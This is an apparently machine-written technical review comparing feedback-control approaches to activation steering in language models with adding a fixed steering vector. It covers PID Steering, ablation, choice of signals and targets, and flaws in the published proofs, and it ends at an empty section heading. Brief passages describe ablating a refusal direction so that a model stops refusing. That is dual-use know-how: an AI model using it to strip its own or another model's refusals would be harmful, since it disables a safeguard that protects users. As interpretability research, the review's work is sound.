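# Feedback control of language model activations, compared with adding a fixed steering vector

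## Steering vectors and the basic ideas of feedback control

A large language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To choose each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can change these numbers partway through the computation. Activation steering changes them to influence what the model writes, without retraining the model or editing the prompt. The simplest form always adds the same vector. Other methods borrow from control engineering, which is also used to design thermostats and autopilots. They measure the activations first and use the measurement to set the size of the change. In the papers that introduce them, these methods often get better results than a fixed vector. It is less clear that measuring is the reason, because many of them also compute their vectors more carefully,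 and a better vector would help even without measuring.

### Activations and steering vectors

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector and pass it through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a running sum, called the residual stream. Each layer reads its input from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention, one part of each layer, carries information from one token's stream to another's. After the last layer, the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token, which completes one forward pass. A sampling step then picks a token, and the process repeats with the longer text.

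"Activation" usually means the residual-stream vector for one token at one layer. In GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, this vector has 1600 numbers. Because the stream is a sum, an outside vector can be added to it in the same way as a layer's output. Elhage and colleagues note that information persists in the stream unless a later layer deletes it, and they saw hints that some components do delete information, so the added vector may not persist.

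*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method under the name activation addition. Earlier work had searched for useful vectors by gradient descent, but Turner and colleagues needed only two forward passes. They ran the model on the words "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the second set from the first. To steer the model, they multiplied this difference by a coefficient, added it to the activations of the user's prompt at the same layer, and let the pass continue. The steered model completed "I hate you because" with a declaration of love instead of an insult. They chose the layer and the coefficient by search. The first version of the paper, *Activation Addition*, gives 3 to 15 as the typical range for the coefficient. Turner and colleagues also report that adding a vector for weddings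 at the best layer raised the share of completions that mentioned the topic from about 2% to more than 90%.

A single pair of prompts makes a noisy vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. Each pair contained the same multiple-choice question twice, once with the answer letter that showed the behaviour and once with the other letter. With x⁺ and x⁻ for the two members of a pair and N for the number of pairs, the steering vector is the difference of the mean activations:

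v = (1/N) · Σ [h(x⁺) − h(x⁻)]

and activation addition with strength α is

h′ = h + αv.

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) describes the method with the same two equations, and fixes the direction, layer, position and strength before any test begins. Turner and colleagues added the vector at a few positions near the start of the prompt, while Panickssery and colleagues added it at every position after the prompt. Panickssery and colleagues also found that raising the multiplier, which sets the vector's strength, far enough made the text worse, as judged by both human readers and GPT-4.

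### The parts of a control loop

An engineering textbook chapter, *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, introduces the vocabulary with a car's cruise control, using a model simple enough to work by hand. The car is the controlled system, its speed is the signal, and 65 miles per hour is the target value, or setpoint. Near that speed, opening the throttle by one more degree adds 10 mph, and a 1% uphill slope reduces the speed by 5 mph. The slope is a disturbance, an influence on the signal that the controller did not cause.

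An open-loop controller ignores the speedometer. It divides 65 by 10, sets the throttle to 6.5 degrees and leaves it there, so the car does 65 on the flat and 60 on the slope. A closed-loop controller computes the error, target minus measured speed, and multiplies it by a gain, which the chapter sets to 10. Solving the equations for the speed gives

speed = (100/101) · target − (5/101) · slope.

The same slope now slows the car by about 0.05 mph. But on a flat road the car does 64.4 mph instead of 65, because this controller opens the throttle only in proportion to the error. An error of about 0.64 mph holds the throttle at about 6.4 degrees, and with no error the throttle would close. Engineers call this gap a steady-state error. A higher gain shrinks it, but too high a gain makes the loop unstable, as when someone turns up a public-address amplifier until it squeals.

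The usual remedy is a PID controller, which adds two more terms. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, write it for language models in this step-by-step form, where e(k) is the error at step k and u(k) the correction:

u(k) = Kp · e(k) + Ki · [e(0) + … + e(k−1)] + Kd · [e(k) − e(k−1)]

The proportional term, with gain Kp, responds to the present error. The integral term adds up past errors, so it can stay above zero after the present error has gone. This lets it remove a steady-state error, which the cruise control could not do, but it can also make the signal overshoot, or pass its target before settling. The derivative term responds to the change in the error and reduces the correction when the error is shrinking fast. If the errors at three successive steps are 6, 4 and 3, and the proportional, integral and derivative gains are 0.5, 0.1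 and 0.2, then at the third step the proportional term is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, the integral term is 0.1 × (6 + 4) = 1.0, and the derivative term is 0.2 × (3 − 4) = −0.2, so the correction is 2.3.

In activation steering, the language model is the controlled system. The signal is usually the projection s = v̂·h, where h is the activation and v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length one. It measures how far the activation extends in the steering direction. The correction is a multiple of v̂. Disturbances include the prompt and every sampled token.

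The effect of adding a fixed steering vector depends heavily on the prompt, judging by a table in Panickssery and colleagues' paper. They steered Llama 2 13B Chat towards corrigibility (here, readiness to accept changes to itself) and combined the vector with system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The same vector and multiplier raised the probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83 with no system prompt, from 0.79 to 0.93 with a system prompt in favour of the behaviour, and from 0.53 to 0.59 with one against it. These are answer probabilities, not projections, so we cannot infer from them how a controller would have performed.

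### One target, two prompts

If two prompts give projections of 2 and 6 at some layer and the target is 8, the errors are 6 and 2, which average 4.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Projection before steering | 2 | 6 |
| After a fixed addition of 4 | 6 | 10 |
| After a correction of half the error | 5 | 7 |
| After a correction equal to the error | 8 | 8 |

The fixed addition gets the average exactly right, since 6 and 10 average 8. It leaves the two prompts as far apart as they were. A correction with gain K turns a projection s into

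s′ = s + K(s* − s) = (1 − K)s + K·s*,

where s* is the target, so the distance between any two prompts shrinks to (1 − K) times what it was. A gain of one half brings it from 4 down to 2, and a gain of one removes it.

In this toy case, a well-chosen constant can fully correct the average projection, so live measurement can help only by reducing the spread around that average. If projections hardly differ across the prompts a model receives in use, feedback adds little.

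In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) prove that the correction in the last row, (s* − s)v̂, is the smallest change to the activation that brings its projection to the target. Any other change that brings the projection to 8 must include a component perpendicular to v̂, which makes the change larger without affecting the projection.

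The example leaves out the text that the model generates. The controller writes directly into the quantity it measures, so reaching 8 is a matter of arithmetic and is not evidence about the text that follows. The textbook chapter describes a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a temperature reading below 300 degrees, and who held the thermometer under cold water while the batch was about to explode. It also describes a thermostat near a fire that reads 68°F while someone in the study shivers. A projection can mislead in a similar way, because the direction may capture only part of the behaviour, or later layers may undo the correction after the controller has taken its reading.

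### Layers or tokens as the clock

A loop needs an order of steps in which to measure, correct and measure again. A language model has two such orders.

On the layer clock, step k is layer k, and the whole loop runs inside one forward pass. Skifstad and colleagues write the steered model as

h(k+1) = f_k(h(k)) + u(k),

where f_k is the computation of layer k and u(k) the correction. There are a few dozen steps, each with a different f_k, and the loop is over when the model produces its token, whether or not the signal has settled.

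On the token clock, step t is the t-th token of the answer, and the controller reads the same layer each time. What lies between two readings is the rest of the network, a random draw of a token, and most of another forward pass. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, whose starting point is that steering every token costs fluency, approximate all of it with one line:

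s(t+1) = φ·s(t) + (1 − φ)·β₀ + g·m(t) + η(t).

Here φ is the share of the projection that carries over from one token to the next, β₀ is the level it returns to without steering, and g is the shift that steering produces. The switch m(t) is 1 if the method steers token t and 0 otherwise, and η(t) is noise.

The PID formula works whether its time steps are layers or tokens, but the integral and derivative terms mean different things in each case. If the earlier errors of 6, 4 and 3 come from successive layers processing the same token, the integral term adds up the shortfall through those layers and resets to zero at the next token. If they come from successive tokens, it adds up the shortfall over a stretch of text, so the controller can respond to a drift that lasts for sentences. Between layers, the derivative term reflects how one layer changed a token's representation, but between tokens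 it compares two different words, and a jump from "the" to "terrible" may have nothing to do with where the text is heading.

Differences in scale also complicate feedback across layers. Skifstad and colleagues point out that activations differ in average size from layer to layer, so a single target would mean a different strength of behaviour at each layer. They therefore scale each layer's target by the distance between the two mean activations there. An integral over layers has the same problem because it adds errors measured on different scales. On the token clock, every reading comes from the same layer, so this problem does not arise.

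A method can also treat layers as time steps and start again at every token. The controller from Skifstad and colleagues does this, making its corrections afresh in each forward pass without planning across tokens. Its corrections still affect later tokens, because attention in later layers lets those tokens draw on the corrected activations, and because the corrected pass changes which word comes next. A fixed vector affects later tokens in the same ways, so influence on later activations is not enough to make a feedback loop; the correction must also depend on a measurement.

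### Changing the prompt

An easy way to check for this dependence is to change the prompt, keep the method's settings fixed, and see whether the vector added at a given layer and position changes. If it stays the same, the method is open loop. A change shows that the vector depends on something about the current run, but one should still check that this is a measured activation. For example, a program that picked its vector by looking for keywords in the prompt would add different vectors to different prompts without measuring the model.

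Activation addition is open loop by this test because it adds the same vector, αv, for prompt A as for prompt B. Nguyen and colleagues class it as a proportional controller, with the difference of means as the error and the strength as the gain. The algebra allows this, since the difference of means is an error averaged over calibration prompts. But once computed, that average is the same for every later prompt, like a cruise control with its throttle fixed for the average slope of the country's roads. Skifstad and colleagues make this objection to Nguyen and colleagues' own method, PID Steering, calling it effectively open loop because its signals are computed offline.

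Directional ablation gives the opposite result. This method, which Arditi and colleagues proposed in 2024, removes a direction from the activation:

h′ = h − (v̂·h)v̂

Directional ablation subtracts 2v̂ for one of the example's prompts and 6v̂ for the other, so both projections end at zero. In control terms, it is a proportional controller with a gain of one and a target of zero, although people who use it seldom describe it that way. Nguyen and colleagues put it in the same class as activation addition, but activation addition adds the same vector when the prompt changes, while ablation adjusts how much it subtracts.

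Researchers usually apply ablation at many places at once. *From Directions to Cones* (2025), a study of how models represent the truth of factual statements, applies it at every layer and every token position. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) explains that this is done because later layers can write the component back after an ablation at one layer. Repeating the ablation also makes it a feedback loop in the stricter sense used in control engineering. A correction at a single layer measures the activation once, before acting, so it can't adjust to its own effect. With ablation at all layers, each new measurement includes whatever the model has rebuilt since the last removal.

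Holding the signal at its target did not fully control the behaviour, however. *From Behavior to Mechanism* removed a direction at all 80 layers of a model and tested the result on two halves of its data. Most of the unwanted behaviour disappeared, but 9 derailed completions remained in one half and 5 in the other, even though the projection onto the direction was zero throughout. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) cautions that an activation may no longer be meaningful to the model once its component along a direction is removed, and one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense.

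The same paper objects that ablation cannot set a behaviour to any level other than removal. Arditi and colleagues had partly met this point by adding the difference-of-means vector r back after the ablation, with r̂ for its unit direction:

h′ = h − (r̂·h)r̂ + r

The refusals that the ablation had suppressed returned. The projection now equals the length of r regardless of its previous value, so this is the correction from the last row of the table with a new target value. That value is the distance between two averages, and the formula doesn't ensure that it is the right amount of refusal for a given prompt.

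## Choosing what to measure and what value to aim for

An engineer building a feedback loop around a language model first has to choose a signal to measure and a target value for it. If the signal misses part of the behaviour, better gains will bring the signal closer to its target, but not necessarily the behaviour as a whole.

### Projections on a difference of means

The usual signal is the projection of the activation onto a difference-of-means direction. Skifstad and colleagues compute a separate unit vector v̂_k for each layer k, so the signal at that layer is s_k = v̂_k·h_k, where h_k is the layer's activation.

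Building this direction takes one forward pass per example prompt and no training. Eshraghi and colleagues estimate that reading the signal, which takes one projection, requires 5,000 to 8,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 5 to 16 billion for a forward pass of the same models. Measurement therefore adds only about a millionth of the compute, which is no reason to prefer a fixed vector.

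Other content in the text affects the reading because the directions for different features are not exactly perpendicular. If an unrelated feature's direction has a cosine of 0.2 with v̂, an activation that extends 10 units along that direction adds 2 to the reading. Corrections also affect the unrelated feature, since pushing the activation 5 units along v̂ moves it 1 unit along that feature's direction. Skifstad and colleagues acknowledge this overlap but found that treating the directions as perpendicular was good enough for steering.

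The direction also depends on the examples used to compute it. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. The vectors often pointed in different directions, yet no prompt type clearly steered better than the others. Two teams that both say they are measuring honesty could therefore get different readings for the same text. A difference of means also includes any other difference between the two sets of examples, such as topic or length.

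### Directions from sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train on the activations of an already trained language model. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary's entries, called features, often correspond to something recognisable, such as cooking terms or expressions of fear. The network's encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder stores each feature's direction.

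Eshraghi and colleagues measured each autoencoder feature's average activation in text with the behaviour (toxic, fearful or sad) and in neutral text. They took the ten features with the largest difference, added up their decoder directions and scaled the sum to length one. The result is again a fixed vector, so measuring an activation along it still takes a single projection, and the autoencoder need not run during generation. However, the method requires an autoencoder already trained for the right model and layer, and training one takes far more work than averaging activations.

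Eshraghi and colleagues expected such a direction to be less entangled with unrelated properties than a plain difference of means. Their experiments do not test this, because every method they compare uses the same direction. They also cite AxBench, a benchmark on which simple baselines rivalled methods based on sparse autoencoders. They do not determine how much the autoencoder's quality matters.

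A direction built this way can miss any part of the behaviour that has no feature in the dictionary. Feature names can also mislead. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found 26 features that distinguished answers matching their question from mismatched ones, and at first called them off-topic detectors. They dropped the name partly because automatic feature labels are often unreliable and partly because roughly half of the features were more active on matching answers.

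### Trained probes

A probe is a classifier that takes activations as its input. The simplest kind computes w·h + b, where h is the activation vector and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A higher value means the label is more probable. A probe requires labelled data and a short training run, after which each reading takes one projection.

Training a probe favours any direction that separates the labels, whether or not the language model uses that direction to produce its output. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) shows that this matters for control, working mainly with Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model, on prompts with a one-token answer, such as "The opposite of hot is". A trained linear probe classified the activations with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, but adding a difference-of-means vector at the early layers did not change the probability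 of the target answer.

He had more success with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer. On his five types of task, the logit lens never gave the right token in layers 0 to 15, and its accuracy rose sharply in layers 18 to 24. Steering towards "Paris" at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The same intervention had no effect at layer 13, the middle of the network.

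A probe at layer 5 could therefore measure a property accurately even if the controller can't influence that property by intervening there. The probe is still useful if the controller applies its correction at another layer, but the controller then has to account for the layers in between.

### Output measures

A controller can also read the model's output. Next-token entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

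H = −Σ p(i) · log p(i),

where p(i) is the probability of token i. The entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token. It needs no example texts, and the model computes the probabilities anyway.

However, the probabilities exist only after the last layer, so a correction at a middle layer has to use the entropy from the previous step. Entropy also rises wherever the next word is hard to guess, such as before a name, whether or not the behaviour is at stake, and it can be low just before an insult. When Eshraghi and colleagues allowed each method to steer only a small share of tokens, methods that picked tokens by projection changed the behaviour two to three times as much as methods that picked them by entropy. They had taken the entropy rule from a larger system that also uses a learned value model and a search, so the comparison tests the signal rather than the full system.

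A classifier applied to the generated text measures the behaviour more directly, but it needs some text to work on and requires running a second model. Eshraghi and colleagues use such classifiers to score finished outputs, not in the feedback loop.

### Setting the target

In symbols, the layer-scaled target of Skifstad and colleagues from the previous section is

s*_k = λ · d_k,

where λ is one number for the whole model and d_k is the distance between the two mean activations. If this distance is 4 at an early layer and 40 at a late one, λ = 1.5 gives targets of 6 and 60. A single target of 20 would ask for five times the distance at the early layer and half of it at the late one.

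Two methods from the previous section are special cases. Directional ablation has λ = 0, and adding the difference-of-means vector back after ablation has λ = 1. The target is λ times the difference between the two groups' average projections, so λ = 1 aims for the average of the wanted examples only if the contrasting examples average zero. Both groups may lie far from zero. For example, if the contrasting prompts have an average projection of 10 and the wanted ones 14, λ = 1 sets a target of 4, which is below both averages, and aiming for 14 takes λ = 3.5.

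In practice, people choose λ by trial and error, and Skifstad and colleagues list sensitivity to it among the limitations of their method. They had models continue "Once upon a time" 500 times per setting and used another language model to count the stories about a chosen concept. The way this count changed with λ differed between concepts, so a value that suits one concept is a poor guide to the right value for another.

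Eshraghi and colleagues standardise the signal instead. They record projections on a set of calibration texts, compute the mean s̄ and the standard deviation σ, and use

(s − s̄) / σ

as the signal. Their target is 0.75, or three quarters of a standard deviation above the calibration mean. With a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 4, this corresponds to a projection of 15. A token with a projection of 9 reads −0.75, so its error is 1.5.

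Subtracting the mean sets the zero point, and dividing by the standard deviation makes errors comparable across models, whose scales can differ greatly. To reduce toxicity, Eshraghi and colleagues added a vector of strength 35 in Gemma 2 2B and of strength 4 in Llama 3.1 8B, but used the same standardised target and the same gains for both. However, the projection that a standardised target corresponds to depends on the calibration texts. If these had been more alike, with a standard deviation of 2, the same target of 0.75 would have meant a projection of 13.5 instead of 15.

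Neither scale measures behaviour, so only a test on generated text can show how toxic the text will be at a target of 0.75 standard deviations. The projections of real examples give a rough upper limit for the target. If texts that clearly show the desired behaviour seldom project above 20, a target of 30 pushes the activation into a range that the later layers rarely received in training, and the text is likely to be less fluent.

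### The smallest correction that reaches the target

The previous section gave (s* − s)v̂ as the smallest correction that brings the signal to a target s*. To derive it, split a candidate correction x into a part along v̂ and a part p perpendicular to it:

x = a·v̂ + p, with v̂·p = 0.

After the correction, the signal is v̂·(h + x) = s + a. The perpendicular part has dropped out, so the correction reaches the target only if a = s* − s. The squared length of x is a² + |p|², which is smallest when p is zero. This leaves

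x = (s* − v̂·h) v̂.

If a two-dimensional activation is (6, 8) and its component along the direction (1, 0) should be 8, the smallest correction is (2, 0). The correction (2, 3) also reaches the target, but its length is about 3.6 instead of 2. The same argument works for a linear probe w·h + b with a target value y*, where the smallest correction to the activation h is (y* − w·h − b)·w / |w|².

"Smallest" here refers to the length of the change, not its effect on the text. A short change in one direction may affect the text more than a longer change in another, because later layers may amplify some directions more than others.

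If the controller measures and corrects at the same layer and token, one step is enough, because it can read the activation exactly and change it at once. A second reading straight after the correction would equal s*, so the error would be zero and an integral term would have nothing to accumulate. A car's speed is different because it responds slowly to the throttle and the speedometer is never perfectly accurate.

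Even here, another operation at the same place can move the signal off its target. For example, Eshraghi and colleagues rescale every steered activation to its original length so that steering doesn't lengthen it. In the two-dimensional case, the original activation has a length of 10, and the corrected activation (8, 8) has a length of about 11.3. Rescaling the corrected activation gives about (7.1, 7.1), which leaves the signal 0.9 short of its target.

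Memory and prediction become useful once layers or tokens separate the correction from the reading it is meant to change. Suppose the controller adds a correction at layer 15 to reach a target reading of 8 at layer 20, and 60% of any change at layer 15 reaches layer 20. Without steering, the reading at layer 20 is 5, so the error is 3. A correction of 3 raises the reading by 1.8, to 6.8.

A controller that can predict the loss divides the error of 3 by 0.6, adds the resulting 5 at layer 15 and reaches the target of 8 at once. To do this it needs a model of the layers, which Skifstad and colleagues' full controller obtains by linearising them. A controller that can't predict the loss can instead keep the correction of 3 for the next token and add the remaining error of 1.2 to it. If nothing else changes, the corrections at successive tokens are 3, 4.2 and 4.68, approaching 5, and the readings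 are 6.8, 7.52 and about 7.81. This method relies on successive tokens being similar, and a change of subject in the text can make the accumulated correction wrong.

### How well signals predict behaviour

In tests by Braun and colleagues, vectors from all seven prompt types moved the behaviour in the intended direction on average, but the effect varied widely between samples and was often reversed. A controller that measures the activation live can correct for differences in where it starts, but like a fixed vector, it will push the wrong way on samples where a higher projection produces less of the behaviour.

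Some of this unreliability is predictable. Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the difference vectors from individual pairs of contrasting examples pointed in similar directions, and when the activations of positive and negative examples were well separated. If the vectors point in very different directions, their average represents them poorly, so the projection of an activation onto that average is a poor signal to measure.

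Billa tested a different predictor of steering's effect, the highest accuracy that the logit lens reached at any layer. Across 24 pairs of concepts, the rank correlation between this accuracy and the largest effect of steering was between 0.86 and 0.91 on five models. The prompts all followed the same pattern so that differences between tasks would not confuse the comparison. His explanation is that a steering vector works when the model's output step turns it into a higher score for the intended token.

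Part of this correlation comes from concepts that the logit lens cannot read at all and for which steering also fails. Without these concepts, the correlation falls to about 0.5 on two smaller models but stays above 0.8 on three others. Grammatical gender was one exception. The logit lens was right half of the time, but steering had almost no effect because the target word already had a probability of about 0.4. Since every answer was a single token, the results also favour late layers, where adding a vector comes close to choosing the word directly. They are weaker evidence about a tone or attitude that develops over a paragraph. For refusal, in fact, Billa found that steering worked at the middle layer.

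A signal can also track only one of two things that usually occur together. For example, Skifstad and colleagues found that a model could stop refusing a request but still not address it.

### Models that recover while steering continues

An intervention's effect on behaviour can also change within one answer. McKenzie and colleagues asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects, and at every generated token they boosted a sparse autoencoder feature unrelated to the question. They set each boost so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for answering the question. In one case, they boosted a feature for body positions while Llama-3.3-70B explained how to calculate a probability. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then gave an explanation that scored 75.

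This model started again in 7.4% of its steered answers, and in 3.8% the last attempt was better than the first. The four smaller models, from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, improved in fewer than 1%. None of the 7,892 answers without steering contained a restart. The count misses answers that returned to the subject without an explicit restart. McKenzie and colleagues tested models from two families, so they could not tell whether size, design or training explains the difference.

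The off-topic text itself can explain most of the restarts, without assuming that the model detects the interference in its own activations. McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic beginnings to the same model with steering switched off. It corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering.

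The improvement after a restart is harder to explain. In 447 cases, McKenzie and colleagues scored how relevant the model's text was while steering continued. The continuation scored 8.7 with no helpful text before it, 30.4 after an on-topic passage written without steering, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. The on-topic words account for about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the correction's particular wording or from some process inside the model.

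For a feedback controller, this recovery is a disturbance that the model itself produces. If it happens in layers after the sensor, the projection can stay on target while the text returns to the subject, and the controller detects no error. If the recovery lowers the projection, the controller steers more strongly to oppose it. Whether that is useful or harmful depends on whether the steering is right. The strength of the disturbance also depends on the prompt. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track whenever it noticed itself going off-topic raised the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%.

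These experiments used vectors chosen to be irrelevant to the question. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether models also resist steering towards something like honesty, where the text can stay on topic.

### Checks before closing the loop

The signal should predict the behaviour on prompts that were not used to build it. Eshraghi and colleagues use separate sets, with 200 examples on each side to build the direction, 100 to calibrate and 300 to evaluate. One can test a signal by having an independent classifier or human raters score unsteered answers, then checking whether answers with higher readings show more of the behaviour. This should hold within each type of prompt and across all of them, because a direction that separates insults from recipes may be useless for ranking insults. A small steering trial should follow, with results for each prompt, since an average would hide the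 reversals that Braun and colleagues found. For now, each new behaviour needs its own test. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists predicting steerability from a description of the behaviour as a long-term aspiration.

The signal may also drift over a long text for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. If the average projection rises by 0.01 per token because the text gets longer, it will have risen by 5 after 500 tokens, and a controller with a fixed target will gradually stop correcting. To account for this, one can record the signal at each position in long unsteered texts whose behaviour stays constant, and subtract any trend. Eshraghi and colleagues generated at most 128 tokens in their main tests and 256 in their tests of instruction following, too few to show whether the signal drifts over longer texts.

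A signal that passes both checks without steering can still fail once steering is on, because the controller now changes the quantity it reads. Eshraghi and colleagues calibrate their methods with steering on because each intervention alters later readings, and settings found on unsteered text would steer too few tokens. If the controller always reaches its target, every corrected reading is the same, so the readings cannot correlate with the behaviour. Testing the signal under steering therefore requires comparing runs with different targets, or reading the signal at a later layer that the controller does not correct. If the signal keeps rising with the target after the behaviour has stopped changing, raising the target further only makes the intervention larger.

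## Computing layer corrections from averaged errors

Besides a signal and a target, a controller needs a rule that turns errors into corrections. PID Steering (Nguyen et al., released in October 2025 and published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) uses the PID formula, with layers as time steps. It works with whole activation vectors instead of projections, and its target at each layer is the average activation over examples of the desired behaviour. It measures all its errors on calibration prompts, before the steered model is used.

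### From two prompt sets to one vector per layer

The method needs one set of prompts that shows the wanted behaviour and one that shows the unwanted behaviour, such as harmless and toxic text. It works through the model from the first layer to the last:

1. Average the activations of each set at layer k. The averaged error r(k) is the wanted average minus the unwanted average.
2. Compute the correction u(k) = Kp · r(k) + Ki · [r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + Kd · [r(k) − r(k−1)].
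3. Add u(k) to the activations of the unwanted set and leave the wanted set alone.
4. Run both sets through the next layer and repeat.

The procedure produces one vector per layer, which the user stores and adds to the activations of every later prompt. When Ki and Kd are zero, it is the same as Mean Activation Transport (Mean-AcT), which Rodriguez and colleagues published in 2025. PID Steering adds the integral and derivative terms.

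Because the errors are vectors, these extra terms can change the direction of a correction as well as its length. Suppose the averaged error is (4, 0) at one layer and (0, 3) at the next, with Kp = 1, Ki = 0.5 and Kd = 0. The correction at the second layer is (0, 3) + 0.5 · (4, 0) = (2, 3), which points about 34 degrees away from that layer's error. Any benefit from PID Steering could therefore come from a better direction, a longer vector or both.

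Nguyen and colleagues call this calibration sequential because it measures each layer's error with the earlier corrections already in place. They also define a version that runs both prompt sets without steering, records the differences at every layer, and computes all the corrections at once from those differences. This is simpler to organise, but it doesn't account for how a correction at one layer carries over into the next. If the correction at layer 10 has already closed most of the gap, a layer 11 vector computed from the unsteered runs will correct for the same gap again.

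### How an averaged error passes through a layer

To predict how the corrections behave, Nguyen and colleagues derive an equation for the averaged error, which they now write as e(k). They consider pairs of one wanted and one unwanted example. For pair i, let eᵢ be the wanted activation minus the unwanted one, and let Aᵢ be the layer's Jacobian, the matrix that converts a small change in the layer's input into the resulting change in its output. Adding u to the unwanted activation reduces the gap entering the layer from eᵢ to eᵢ − u, so the gap leaving it is about Aᵢ(eᵢ − u). The average over all pairs is

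e(k+1) = A · e(k) − A · u(k) + w(k),

where A is the average Jacobian and w(k) is a disturbance.

The disturbance appears because the average of products usually differs from the product of the averages. Suppose two pairs have gaps of 2 and 6, and the layer multiplies the smaller gap by 0.8 and the larger one by 1.2. The gaps become 1.6 and 7.2, which average 4.4. The average gap times the average multiplier is 4, so the disturbance w is 4.4 − 4 = 0.4. The disturbance also includes the error from treating the layer as linear, which grows roughly with the square of the gap left after the correction.

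Differences between prompts therefore affect the equation only by changing the average error. That error can reach zero while the prompts' activations stay as far apart as before, as in the first section's example of a fixed addition.

### A worked case with one number per layer

The simplest version replaces the vectors by single numbers and makes every layer behave alike. Let A = 1 and w = 1, so that each layer passes the gap on unchanged and then widens it by 1. With Kp = 0.5, no other terms and a starting error of 8, sequential calibration gives

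e(k+1) = e(k) − 0.5 · e(k) + 1 = 0.5 · e(k) + 1.

The errors fall from 8 to 5, 3.5 and 2.75, and eventually settle at 2. At that point the correction is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which offsets what each layer adds. Raising the gain Kp shrinks the remaining error, which here is w/Kp, but no finite gain removes it.

| Averaged error at layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 | 23 |
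| Proportional, all layers at once | 8 | 5 | 1.5 | −2.5 | −7 | −23.5 | −89.5 |
| Proportional, sequential | 8 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.75 | 2.38 | 2.05 | 2.00 |
| Proportional and integral, sequential | 8 | 5 | 2.7 | 1.05 | −0.05 | −1.11 | −0.07 |

The row for all layers at once uses half the unsteered error at each layer, so its corrections are 4, 4.5, 5 and so on. They keep growing even after the steered error has changed sign. A real network would not stay linear this far, and a user would lower the strength or steer fewer layers, but sequential calibration avoids this accumulation of corrections.

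Nguyen and colleagues conclude that every method they class as a proportional controller, including Mean-AcT and activation addition, has a steady-state error. This follows from the equation for sequential Mean-AcT, but not for activation addition with vectors from unsteered runs, because there the correction is not proportional to the error that remains after steering. In the table, such a method has no steady state.

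The last row adds an integral term with Ki = 0.1. To hold the error at zero, the controller must supply a correction of 1 at every layer, all of it from the integral term's stored sum. That sum must therefore equal 10, because 0.1 × 10 = 1, but by layer 4 it has reached 16.75. The sum falls only while the error is negative, so the error has to drop below zero and stay there for a while. Engineers expect this overshoot from integral control, and Nguyen and colleagues describe the same mechanism.

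### Which disturbances the integral term can cancel

In the general case, Nguyen and colleagues split the disturbance into a matched part, which some correction could reproduce or oppose after passing through the layer, and an unmatched part, which no correction can produce. For example, if a layer kept only the first coordinate of every change to its input, a disturbance of (1, 0) would be matched and one of (0, 1) would be unmatched.

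In their proof, the integral term leaves the unmatched part of the disturbance and a remainder that depends on how fast the required stored sum changes from layer to layer. Their proposition omits this remainder and treats the matched part as cancelled exactly. The averaged error goes to zero only if A and w both settle to constants and the disturbance is entirely matched.

The matching condition may be easier to meet than the constancy condition. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the average Jacobian is the identity matrix plus a change. A matrix of that form is usually invertible, and when it is, every disturbance is matched. But each layer has its own weights, so there is no obvious reason for w to be the same at, for example, layers 5 and 20.

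The printed stability proof also contains a sign error. Nguyen and colleagues bound the sizes of the error and the stored sum with a two-by-two matrix, but they write q + Mh in its characteristic equation instead of q − Mh. Here q bounds the effect of the proportional loop, M bounds the size of the Jacobian, and h is the integral gain. With the sign corrected, the equation has a root above one whenever h is positive, so the bound grows with depth and cannot establish stability. The worked case doesn't depend on this proof, and one can check directly that its errors converge, but the general claim for changing layers needs a different argument.

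The result about overshoot has a similar gap. Nguyen and colleagues state that a derivative term reduces the first overshoot or leaves it unchanged. Their proof compares the two controllers over a single step and assumes they have the same error and stored sum just before the peak, but the derivative term affects both from the start. In the worked case, a derivative gain of 0.2 weakens the early corrections while the error is falling. The stored sum then climbs to about 18.5 instead of 16.75, and the overshoot grows from 1.11 to 1.25. Without a disturbance, the same gains do reduce the overshoot, from 2.13 to 2.10, so whether a derivative term helps depends on the case.

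### Steady state in a few dozen layers

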